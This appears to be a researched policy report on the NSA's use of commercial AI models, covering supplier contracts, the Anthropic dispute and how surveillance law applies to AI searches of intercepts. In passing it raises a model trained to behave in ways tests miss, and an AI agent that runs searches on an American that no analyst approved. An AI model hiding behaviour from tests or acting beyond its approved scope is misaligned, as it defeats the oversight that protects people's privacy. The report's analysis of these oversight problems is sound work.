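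For secret material, the intelligence agencies mostly run models in isolated data centers that Amazon operates. These never connect to the public internet, so the engineer's email stays inside. But someone has to bring in each new version of a model, and the data centers need chips that can run it. In May 2026 they didn't have enough of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT required. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the shortage had hampered the NSA and the CIA in testing or using those versions. Although the NSA could transcribe a million short calls a day with fewer than a hundred processors, it could still lack the hardware for the best language models.

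The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips, which Congress still had to fund, and shifted $800 million from elsewhere to buy computing capacity sooner. Money alone wouldn't add capacity quickly, because companies can't readily convert ordinary data centers to classified work. Classified data centers are physically separate and have stricter security. A Pentagon official later told the Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). It is unclear from the article whether this was on a classified network.

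An open-weight model gives the agency the most control. Nobody outside the agency sees its questions, the developer can't withdraw the model, and the NSA can train it further on its own intercepts. But the agency also has to find and fix the model's faults itself. Crouse reports in *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal* that Meta's Llama models are available to US agencies for national security work. Many other open models come from Chinese companies, and the NSA would have good reason to worry that a developer had trained a model to behave in ways that tests wouldn't reveal.

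| | Company's online service | Copy on a classified network | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who outside the agency could see the questions | The company | Possibly company staff with security clearances | Nobody |
| When new versions arrive | Almost at once | After a transfer, if the chips can run them | When the agency downloads and tests them |
| Who could end access | The company or the government | The government, or the company if the contract allows it | Only the government |

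An agency can use all three. For example, a small open model could filter millions of messages first, and a stronger commercial model on the classified network could then process those that remain.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including military intelligence, according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

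Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials say the company started with 25 pages of restrictions and cut them to these two. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, replied that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles. The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not insert itself into the chain of command, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth's comparison is imperfect because an AI company may keep running and updating a model after selling it, whereas Raytheon hands over its missiles.

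President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, PBS reported. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a "supply chain risk," which barred the military from using its products. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

The NSA belongs to the same department but kept using Anthropic's technology. A Pentagon memo of 6 March allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" where "no viable alternative exists," according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). It is unclear whether the NSA got its exemption this way. Two sources said in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had given the model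 to only about 40 organizations because it was so good at hacking.

In May the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorized the NSA to keep using Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, partly because it could run on the older chips the agencies already had. Officials were also finalizing a classified contract with Anthropic that omitted the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the use of the model on Americans' data. The Pentagon had rejected a similar limit, but officials said the spy agencies were comfortable with this one because the law already restricts the NSA and the CIA in collecting information on Americans.

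A ban on using Americans' data is hard to apply to intercepts. The purchasing manager's mailbox may contain letters from an American pump maker, and other software would have to recognize and remove them before the model processed the rest. That software could easily miss an American writing from a foreign address.

The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the defenses of US military networks. It was also looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Pentagon wasn't allowing Claude for intelligence analysis or for writing code. The agency's best-documented use of a commercial model is therefore for hacking or defending against it, not for the sifting Imbordino described.

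About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency by June, according to a Financial Times report cited in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). Having them on site would help the agency get more out of the model, but would also make the agency more dependent on one company's staff.

A widely repeated account of what Mythos could do seems to be wrong. In June Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized test of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

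That article mainly reported that the agency had lost some of its access. The administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic that month, citing national security, and the company had to pull back its newest models, including Mythos 5. On Friday 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5. One of Defense One's two anonymous sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who corrected Warner's story said the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos altogether, because their permission to use it came through Anthropic's early-access program. The administration lifted the restrictions within weeks, without a public explanation.

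The only known interruption of the NSA's access to Anthropic's models came from the government's own export rules, though some defense officials had argued that the quarrel over contract terms proved the company couldn't be relied on when the military needed it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, made a better argument in May, that the department had been wrong to rely so heavily on a single supplier. With several equally good models, the NSA could have switched when it lost Mythos 5. But it had few alternatives that spring, because it lacked the chips for OpenAI's newest models and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover the agency.

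### What other suppliers allow

On 28 February, OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on classified work. It added to the terms within days, after critics called them vague. Under the revised agreement, the department's intelligence agencies, "like the NSA," can't use the company's services without a new agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said in Fortune (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency is also excluded. In May the NSA still had no agreement with OpenAI, though intelligence officials hoped that the Anthropic contract would lead to one. Kosiba named no companies in August, so it is unclear whether the NSA now has an agreement with OpenAI.

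The revised terms forbid anyone to "intentionally" use OpenAI's system to spy on Americans in the United States, including by deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The ban's scope depends heavily on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate," as well as on what the law counts as domestic surveillance. An analyst who reads an American's replies to the purchasing manager isn't deliberately tracking the American, but the model may still summarize those replies. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's muddled explanations raised further questions about how far it would go along with the government.

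OpenAI responds that its protections don't depend on wording alone. The model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safeguards, including software that checks for forbidden uses. OpenAI employees with security clearances also help oversee the work. These measures would make a violation easier to catch, but they would also be awkward for a spy agency, because outsiders could presumably see some of what its analysts were doing.

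The military would like models to refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document calls for OpenAI to provide a version with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document concerns the wider military, but the NSA has the same practical reason to want fewer refusals. A model trained not to help people build missiles might refuse to explain an intercepted parts list, and an analyst would have to do that work by hand.

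Google's terms are looser than OpenAI's. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The Next Web quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." If the oversight condition applies to both uses, the clause would permit domestic mass surveillance with such oversight. Google also has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful decisions, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google must adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

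Public accounts of Google's deal neither include nor exclude the NSA by name, but the deal may well cover the agency because it is part of the department. Built In describes similar language in the Pentagon's agreements with xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it is also unclear whether those cover the NSA. The Intercept has obtained one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's, and was still waiting for the others in September.

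Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, studies how contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws or regulations, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Contracts can be more precise than laws and quicker to change. But the parties can keep them secret, and OpenAI and the Pentagon took only days to rewrite the surveillance terms in their contract.

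### The directives of June 2026

An executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA an early look at some new models. Under the order, the agency's director consults other government offices and then decides which models are good enough at hacking to need extra scrutiny. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

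Analysts need more than access for testing. Testers need a model for a few weeks to see how well it attacks networks, while analysts need it every day, on a classified network and under terms that allow it to read intercepts. Kosiba's August remarks didn't establish that the program was fully running or that any company had handed over a model. The White House had told developers that the program wouldn't cover open-weight models, but the NSA can download those once they are public.

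A national security directive from the same month bears more directly on Imbordino's plans. It instructs defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, and encourages the government to buy from a range of companies so that it doesn't depend on one. Kosiba's "all the models" nearly restates this policy. However, the agency still can't run a model that needs chips it doesn't have, and each company still has to agree to terms.

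Under the two documents, the NSA judges the companies' models while trying to buy them. A company that wants a favorable decision may find it hard to refuse to sell to the agency, even though the testing program is voluntary.

### Five mission centers

Around the time of the summit, Rudd told NSA staff that five "mission centers" would replace the existing directorates. The centers will cover AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, according to Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. Imbordino's directorate will presumably become the cybersecurity center or part of it. Matishak's sources said the overhaul is meant to get intelligence to the battlefield faster.

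The heads of the centers had only until the end of September to submit plans. Work was to start in mid-October, and officials hoped the centers would be fully operational by January 2027. These dates come from Washington Post reporting, as relayed by Francis (2026) in *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*.

Public reports don't describe what the AI center will do. It might choose and buy models for the other four centers, or build tools itself. It might also collect intelligence on other countries' AI. If it builds tools for ranking messages, its engineers will need to work closely with the other centers' analysts, or the tools will lack local knowledge, as the university's security agent did.

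Rudd and Kosiba know that moving this fast will "break things," a current and a former official told Matishak. A former official quoted by the Post said Rudd had admitted that leaders didn't know how they would carry out the plan and would "rush into reversible decisions, in case it is wrong." Rushing into reversible decisions is a sensible way to try out software, which an agency can switch off, but it is riskier in a reorganization, because people who leave during a botched one may not return when the agency reverses it.

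The agency's record partly supports the doubters. Its last overhaul on this scale, called NSA21, began about a decade ago and was meant to take two years. One former official said the broader effort was still unfinished, and Matishak found current and former officials who considered it a failure that had added bureaucratic confusion. The agency started another plan, EVO25, around the beginning of Trump's second term but abandoned it.

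Nakasone, who took over the agency two years into NSA21, is more favorable to the new plan. He said in October that the world has changed so much that it is "hard to imagine" the agency not changing. But he added that the result depends on "how you implement the change," according to Otto. Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board, which gives him an interest in a more AI-minded NSA, though his caution about implementation doesn't obviously serve that interest.

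Little public news of the centers has appeared since then, and neither the NSA nor the press seems to have confirmed that they opened on time. Intelligence Online reported in *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) that the NSA was running a recruitment drive in early November while it created the centers.

### Staff lost and wanted back

The agency is recruiting after a year of deliberate cuts. It lost about 2,000 people in 2025, roughly 5% of the 39,000 given in the Maryland document. It dismissed some of them, while others left voluntarily or agreed to resign in return for pay over a fixed period. In April 2025 the administration fired Haugh, the director who had given the figure of 7,000 AI users, and the agency's top lawyer also lost her job. The NSA then had an acting director until Rudd was confirmed in March 2026. Nextgov/FCW reported low morale and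 gaps in leadership.

By September 2026 the agency was "begging people to come back, especially leaders," a former official told the Post. Rudd was also considering outsiders to run the new centers, which annoyed some staff.

More departures may be coming. According to figures Nakasone cited, half of the government's entire national security workforce is over 50, only 10% is under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately. If the same share of the NSA's staff can retire now, that is around 5,000 people, more than twice as many as left in 2025.

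Managers could see AI as a way to handle the same volume of data with fewer people. That may be true for a first pass over messages that nobody reads now, but it is less likely to be true for checking the results. Experienced analysts' checks are probably the most useful, since skilled people deferred less to the AI in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, but many of these analysts are near retirement. A new recruit can learn in a day to put questions to an AI agent, but will need much longer to learn that Plant 12 is the missile institute and to notice when a report has left it out.

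## What surveillance law lets AI do with the data

An AI system that reads messages the NSA already holds doesn't collect anything new, so Imbordino's plan depends mostly on the rules for searching, keeping and sharing stored data. Those rules seem to be written for an analyst who types names into a search box. In Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, points out that Congress has not dealt with the use of AI in the best-known surveillance program. She adds that any decisions about language models by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which reviews the program mostly in secret, are classified.

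### Three routes to the same email

The NSA could obtain an email from the purchasing manager to the freight broker under one of three legal authorities. Which one applies depends on who and where the target is, and where the agency collects the message.

| Authority | When it would cover the manager's email | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333 | He is abroad, and the NSA taps a link abroad | The executive branch alone |
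| Section 702 | He is abroad, and the NSA gets the email inside the United States | The FISC approves general procedures each year, and the NSA picks the targets |
| Individual FISC order | He is visiting Houston | A FISC judge, for each target |

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the government must show probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or its agent to get an individual order. It generally needs such an order to target an American. By the early 2000s, many foreigners abroad were using American email companies, and collecting their messages inside the United States could require an order for each person. Congress removed that requirement in 2008 by adding Section 702.

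Executive Order 12333 is the loosest of the three, and no court supervises collection under it. The order permits bulk collection, in which an agency takes in everything on a channel without naming a target. According to Patel, the NSA used a program called SOMALGET to record virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

The NSA could hold two copies of the same email, obtained from different sources and subject to different rules. Nearly all the public debate concerns Section 702, although most NSA reports don't use data collected under it.

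### Americans in the data

Suppose a woman who sells pumps for an Ohio company emails a purchasing manager overseas. He is a foreigner, and the NSA is collecting his emails under Section 702. The NSA isn't allowed to target her under that law, but it gets her emails to him anyway, which the agencies call incidental collection. Four federal appeals courts have found this reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review. Nobody outside the government knows how many such messages the NSA has collected, because it has refused to estimate the number.

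Reed is a U.S. person, a category that mainly covers citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they are. Minimization rules, one of two sets of rules that protect her, limit what agencies keep and share. Agencies must delete irrelevant information about U.S. persons when they recognize it, and they generally delete unreviewed messages after five years. A report must normally replace Reed's name with a label such as "USP1," unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence or the information is evidence of a crime. A reader who wants the name must ask for it, and the agency logs the request.

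Querying rules limit searches of the raw data. An analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that aren't too broad, and a written justification based on facts. The FBI, which also investigates crimes inside the United States, must follow additional rules. Its staff usually need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search for an American, and the deputy director's approval if the person is an elected official or a journalist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

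The FBI is also the main reason for public distrust. It has run searches on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026).

Data collected under Executive Order 12333 has similar but weaker protections. The executive branch writes and supervises them, and they differ between agencies. Patel notes that the FBI has no specific querying rules for this data.

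### A lapsed law that still operates

Congress let Section 702 lapse for the first time on 12 June 2026, after two short extensions. But the FISC had approved another year of surveillance in March, and existing authorizations stay in force until they expire. So the NSA can still get the manager's email from his American provider, and the querying and minimization rules still apply. The Brennan Center calculates that this can continue until 17 March 2027.

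Two providers privately warned in 2024 that they would stop complying if the law lapsed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). But their legal position looks weak, because the transition rules preserve both the orders to companies and the companies' protection from lawsuits, and the FISC can hold a company in contempt. In 2008 the court enforced an order issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains.

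After March, the government would generally need an individual order for each target whose messages it collects inside the United States. To cover as many targets as in 2025, the court would have to decide about 1,400 applications every working day. Many would probably fail, because a foreigner can have useful information without being a foreign power's agent. The application for the purchasing manager, who works for a trading company, might be one of them. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

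In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were nevertheless among those pushing for renewal before that majority arrived. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it to the bill so late. Whether the bill would include Section 702 was still unsettled on 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a 4 December roundup,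 reported no later decision.

### When sorting counts as searching

The legal status of AI triage depends largely on whether it counts as processing data or querying it. In 2023 the NSA rewrote its procedures to exclude "processing" from the definition of a query. Processing now includes "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. It excludes actions that show information to a person and actions in which a machine itself uses the information in an investigation or analysis.

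The FISC approved the change. It reasoned that privacy is at stake when someone or something retrieves a message and inspects or uses it, not when software merely makes the message searchable. The court also accepted a classified NSA system that automatically sorts the collection into smaller sets, because analysts still had to run a proper query to see what was in them. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that processes data on arrival but returns nothing until an analyst searches. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that both agencies were probably using something like a search engine with a language model, but the public versions of the opinions omit the details.

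A second series of decisions concerns filters. In August 2024 officials at the Justice Department learned of an "advanced filter function" in an FBI system. Users could look up a foreign target, open a list of people in contact with that target, pick one and read that person's messages. The FBI had not counted this as a query, but the department concluded that it was one, and the FBI turned the tool off in early 2025. By then nobody could establish whether the searches had followed the rules, because the FBI had not kept enough records.

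On 17 March 2026 the FISC renewed the program but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The New York Times reported that the agencies had to redesign the tools. It said the court had found that filtering a foreign target's messages for those involving an American counts as a query about the American, which is subject to stricter limits. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this, but it obtained the administration's talking points, which say only that the approach "could present deficiencies."

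The administration had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reported that the administration planned to appeal, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the Times, reported that the Justice Department was appealing. No outcome seems to be public.

The opinion is overdue for release. The government has 180 days to release FISC opinions that contain significant legal interpretations, according to The American Prospect (2026). It met that deadline in 2025, when ODNI (2025) published that March's opinion after 178 days. This year's deadline was 13 September. PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* reports that EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*,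 accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The opinion was still unpublished in early December, so anyone who applies it to AI has to rely on press accounts of its reasoning.

### A prompt that names an American

Suppose an analyst asks a language model what Dana Reed has written to the purchasing manager. Under Section 702, this is clearly a query about a U.S. person. The system uses Reed's name as a term to retrieve messages, and the FISC treats the whole process, from entering the term to retrieving a message, as a single act. Using a language model for part of that process shouldn't change this. The analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose and a written reason before the search starts.

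Courts disagree about whether the analyst also needs a warrant. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the stored data is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, so each search for an American must be reasonable on its own. It sent the case back to a trial court, which ruled in 2025 that the Constitution requires a warrant for certain queries, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. The FISC has consistently held that no warrant is necessary because, looking at the program as a whole, it finds that the rules on targeting, minimization and querying together protect Americans enough.

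*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the FISC. The appeals court had compared the data to a seized phone, which can reveal nearly everything about its owner, whereas Section 702 data should contain only Reed's messages with foreign targets. This distinction is fair for someone like Reed, who has one foreign customer, but weaker for an American journalist or aid worker who writes to dozens of targets. It is also weaker if AI combines the messages with other data about the same person. ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) warns that such data could include location and browsing records bought from data brokers.

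An AI agent raises a further legal problem because it chooses its own searches. If an analyst asks about the manager's suppliers, the agent may come across Reed's name and search for that next. By the FISC's reasoning, the search for Reed is also a query and needs its own justification beforehand. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that current AI probably can't provide one, because it would have to look in the protected database to find its reason. If so, the agent should stop and ask the analyst before it searches for Reed. It could do so only if it recognized her as an American, and no published ruling covers an agent that fails to recognize one.

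### A topic prompt that turns one up

Now suppose the analyst asks only who supplied the manager's pumps. The model replies that an Ohio company did, and cites an email from Reed.

The prompt still counts as a query because it retrieves messages for a person to read. It needs a foreign intelligence purpose, which the missile inquiry provides, and the analyst must record the reason for it. If the analyst puts the answer in a report, the minimization rules apply to Reed's name.

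It is much less clear whether the stricter rules for searches about Americans apply, because those rules depend on search terms and the analyst entered none that identify Reed. An ordinary keyword search for "pumps" could also have found the email by accident, but a model that searches by meaning makes it easy to find a particular American without naming them. Patel gives the example of asking who is organizing a protest. The model could pick out an American whose messages never use the word "protest".

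The March ruling, if the Times described it correctly, would apply to some of these searches. A follow-up request for only the American's side of the correspondence looks very much like the filter the court objected to. It is harder to tell whether the ruling applies when the model narrows the results itself. It might retrieve 40 of the manager's emails, rank Reed's six as the most relevant and base its whole answer on them. The analyst would not have selected an American, but would end up reading the same messages as someone who had. Nothing public indicates whether the court considered this.

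Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center wants Congress to define a query as any search meant to find or access information about Americans, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved." Her definition would cover the protest prompt if the analyst wanted to identify an American. It would probably not cover the question about pumps, and perhaps it shouldn't, since the analyst was not looking for information about Americans when asking it.

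### Scanning without a prompt

ARI describes a third possibility, an AI model that continuously scans the collection and flags whatever fits a description. At the NSA, such a model might read each message as it arrives and label some "possible missile parts."

Under the 2023 ruling, the labeling by itself counts as processing, so it needs no separate justification. The court even thought that processing might increase privacy. This is plausible, because if software discards a farmer's messages about irrigation, no analyst has to read them.

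An alert on an analyst's screen can't count as processing, because it presents information for human inspection. It may count as a query, but the rules require a reason before each query, and here nobody asked anything. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* interprets the FISC as in effect requiring a person to start every query. An analyst might write one justification for a standing search that runs for six months, but no public ruling settles whether that would be enough.

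The NSA could also avoid using alerts. The software might put 2,855 of 10 million messages in a set labeled "missile parts," which the analyst would then query with a proper justification. This resembles the sorting system that the court accepted. The analyst's search would be lawful and logged, but the earlier sorting, which determines whose messages are put in front of a person, would not count as a search.

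The ruling leaves the line between organizing data and using it unclear. "Invoice, Arabic, twelve pages" is plainly a label, but "Probably a supplier to the missile program" is closer to an analyst's conclusion, even if the software stores it in the same field. The court considered machines that cause harm without human help, and gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list. That action goes beyond processing, and a label that only moves Reed's emails up a queue falls somewhere between the two.

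Legal scholars mostly hold that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by itself, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes the related test of whether the system makes protected information observable outside itself. The campaign group Restore the Fourth takes the opposite position in *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026). It wants the law to treat a language model's every intake of an American's message as a query that requires a warrant. This would close the gap but be nearly impossible to follow, because software often has to read a message to find out that an American wrote it, and by then it would already have broken the rule.

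### Rules that relied on slow readers

Critics argue more broadly that the old rules worked partly because nobody had time to read everything. In a collection as large as the missile inquiry's, most Americans' messages would have gone unread whatever the rules allowed. A language model can read them all, which removes that protection without any change in the law.

Patel applies this argument to each of the main safeguards. Agencies may keep a message beyond five years if a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorized intelligence purpose. Writing these justifications used to take time, but a model could draft thousands. An official who spent 30 seconds on each could sign 960 in an eight-hour day, but could hardly review them properly. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially useful, reasoning that a future model could find something in them.

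Masking has a similar weakness. Three reports might separately mention a U.S. person who sells pumps, one who lives in Ohio and one who attended a trade fair in Hamburg. A model could work out that all three are Dana Reed without anyone filing a request to unmask her. A determined person could already do this in an afternoon with a search engine, but a model could do it faster.

Mistakes about people are also hard to discover. If a model flags someone as a future attacker and no attack happens, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's mind. Patel argues that testing can't settle which, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. This objection applies more strongly to predicting what individuals will do than to finding emails about pumps, because an analyst can usually read an email and tell whether it is about pumps.

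Restore the Fourth imagines an agent asking a chatbot for every message that is more likely than not to contain evidence of terrorism, and assumes that nobody would have to log or justify the request. Under the FISC's reasoning, the prompt is a query because it retrieves messages for a person to read, so it would have to be logged and justified. It might also be too broad to be legal. But the FBI's filter shows that an agency can run searches for a long time without treating them as queries, so such prompts could still go unlogged in practice, even though the law requires logging.

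It is also unclear how much the FISC knows about the software. In Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, former officials who consider Section 702 indispensable suggested that Congress ask whether the court had received a full description of every AI system used on the data. There seems to be no public answer.

### The government's case

The government defends the surveillance program as a whole and has said little publicly about AI. Officials say that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary, relies on Section 702 information. They also credit the program with helping to stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. Klein (2026), in *Review and Reform*, told senators that the program provides intelligence "at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible." George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that it is also valuable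 against foreign hackers, which would make it important to Imbordino's directorate.

These claims are plausible, but they mostly support collecting foreigners' messages, more than searching the collection for Americans, which is the subject of the warrant dispute. According to ARI, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the program's main watchdog, reported in 2023 that the agencies had not shown those searches to be nearly as valuable as the program overall. Intelligence officials respond that analysts often search for an American at the start of an inquiry, when they have only a hunch and couldn't yet satisfy a judge. They add that applying for warrants would slow urgent cases.

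On compliance, supporters point to a steep fall in the FBI's searches for Americans:

| Year | FBI searches for U.S. persons |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, credits the reforms that Congress passed in 2024 with a "dramatic effect." Much of the fall came before that law, though the law wrote some of the FBI's earlier internal changes into statute. The counts also leave out searches made with the filter. Gerstell replied that most of these searches would probably have complied, since they narrowed searches that were already legal, but acknowledged that there is no data to prove it. The fall is so large that the missing searches probably don't account for all of it, but nobody can say how much they would change the later figures.

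The third part of the defense is that people remain in charge. Kosiba has promised repeated human checks, and the FISC apparently insists that people start queries. A person who approves each search can stop an improper one if the software shows what it is about to search for. But if an analyst approved a prompt about pumps and the agent then ran 50 searches the analyst never saw, the approval would do little to protect Reed.

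### The bills before Congress

The main proposals differ most on whether officials would need a warrant to read Americans' messages.

| Bill | Warrant rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8035 | None | Extends Section 702 unchanged |
| S. 3893 | Warrant to search for Americans | Narrows the range of companies that must help |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act (S. 4082) | Warrant to read the contents, but not to check whether a person appears in the data | Restricts buying Americans' data from brokers |
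| S. 4738 | Warrant or FISC order to read the contents found by a search about an American or a person in the United States | Covers automated searches and requires records |

The Government Surveillance Reform Act partly answers the objection about hunches. An analyst could still check whether Reed had been in contact with a foreign target, and would need a warrant only to read what she wrote. In an emergency that threatened death or serious injury, officials could read it without a warrant and explain to the FISC and Congress within 14 days.

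Two days before the lapse, Senator Ron Wyden introduced S. 4738, *To implement reforms relating to foreign intelligence surveillance authorities* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would define a query as the use of "any technique, whether manual or automated," to detect or retrieve Section 702 information. The stricter rules would apply if the search used terms associated with an American, or if a significant purpose was to find information about Americans. The bill makes exceptions for consent, emergencies and defending networks against attack, so much of the cybersecurity directorate's work might not need a warrant.

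The bill would settle some of the open cases. A prompt that named Reed would require a warrant before anyone read her emails. So would the prompt about the protest, if its purpose was to find Americans. The question about pumps would not require one, even if the answer cited Reed. Continuous scanning for missile parts would count as a query because it detects information, even if no one saw the results. Counting it as a query would largely undo the 2023 ruling on processing, at least for software that looks for particular subjects.

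The bill's warrant rule would forbid officials to "access" an American's messages, but the bill doesn't define the word. If the analyst reads an AI summary of Reed's six emails that says she sold twelve pumps at a discount, the analyst has learned what the emails contain without opening them. A court would probably call that access, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says whether the rule covers summaries.

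Wyden's text amends Section 702, which has since lapsed, so Congress would have to revive that law or write the same rules into a new bill. The text also wouldn't cover data collected under Executive Order 12333. If only the Section 702 copy of Reed's email required a warrant, an analyst might still be able to read the 12333 copy without one.

### What an AI search would have to record

S. 4738 would require an electronic record of each query with its search terms, its date, the official responsible and the facts that justify it. That is enough to reconstruct a keyword search but not a search by a language model, which can turn one question into dozens of searches and may match messages by meaning rather than by specific words.

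To check an AI search properly, an auditor would need something closer to this:

| Record | Why an auditor would need it |
|---|---|
| The prompt, and a justification written before the search | To see what the analyst wanted and why |
| Every search and filter the agent used | To find a search for Reed behind a question about pumps |
| The messages retrieved, and which ones the analyst opened | To see whether the system concentrated on Americans |
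| The full answer | To find out what the analyst learned from summaries |
| The versions of the model and its instructions | To tell whether an update changed what it searched for |

The model's answer has to be saved when it is given because the model may respond differently if asked again. An auditor who repeated the prompt a year later might get an answer that doesn't mention Reed and wrongly conclude that the analyst hadn't seen her emails.

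Most of this is technically easy. Software can record its own steps more completely than an analyst would, and the NSA's security guidance already recommends detailed logs whenever a model uses a tool. The number of searches would be harder to handle. If 1,000 analysts each entered 20 prompts a day and each prompt led to 30 searches, auditors would face 600,000 searches a day. They would have to review a sample, preferably with extra attention to searches that returned Americans' messages. To find those searches, the agency would need to use software to guess who is American, and the resulting list would itself be sensitive.

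Under the bill, agencies would have to attribute an automated query to the official who was its "proximate cause" (roughly, the person whose action led directly to it). For a prompt, that is the analyst who typed it. But a continuous scan may be one that an analyst requested, an engineer built, and nobody turned off after both moved to other jobs. A sensible rule would make a named official renew each scan every few months, with a new justification and a count of the Americans whose messages it had flagged.
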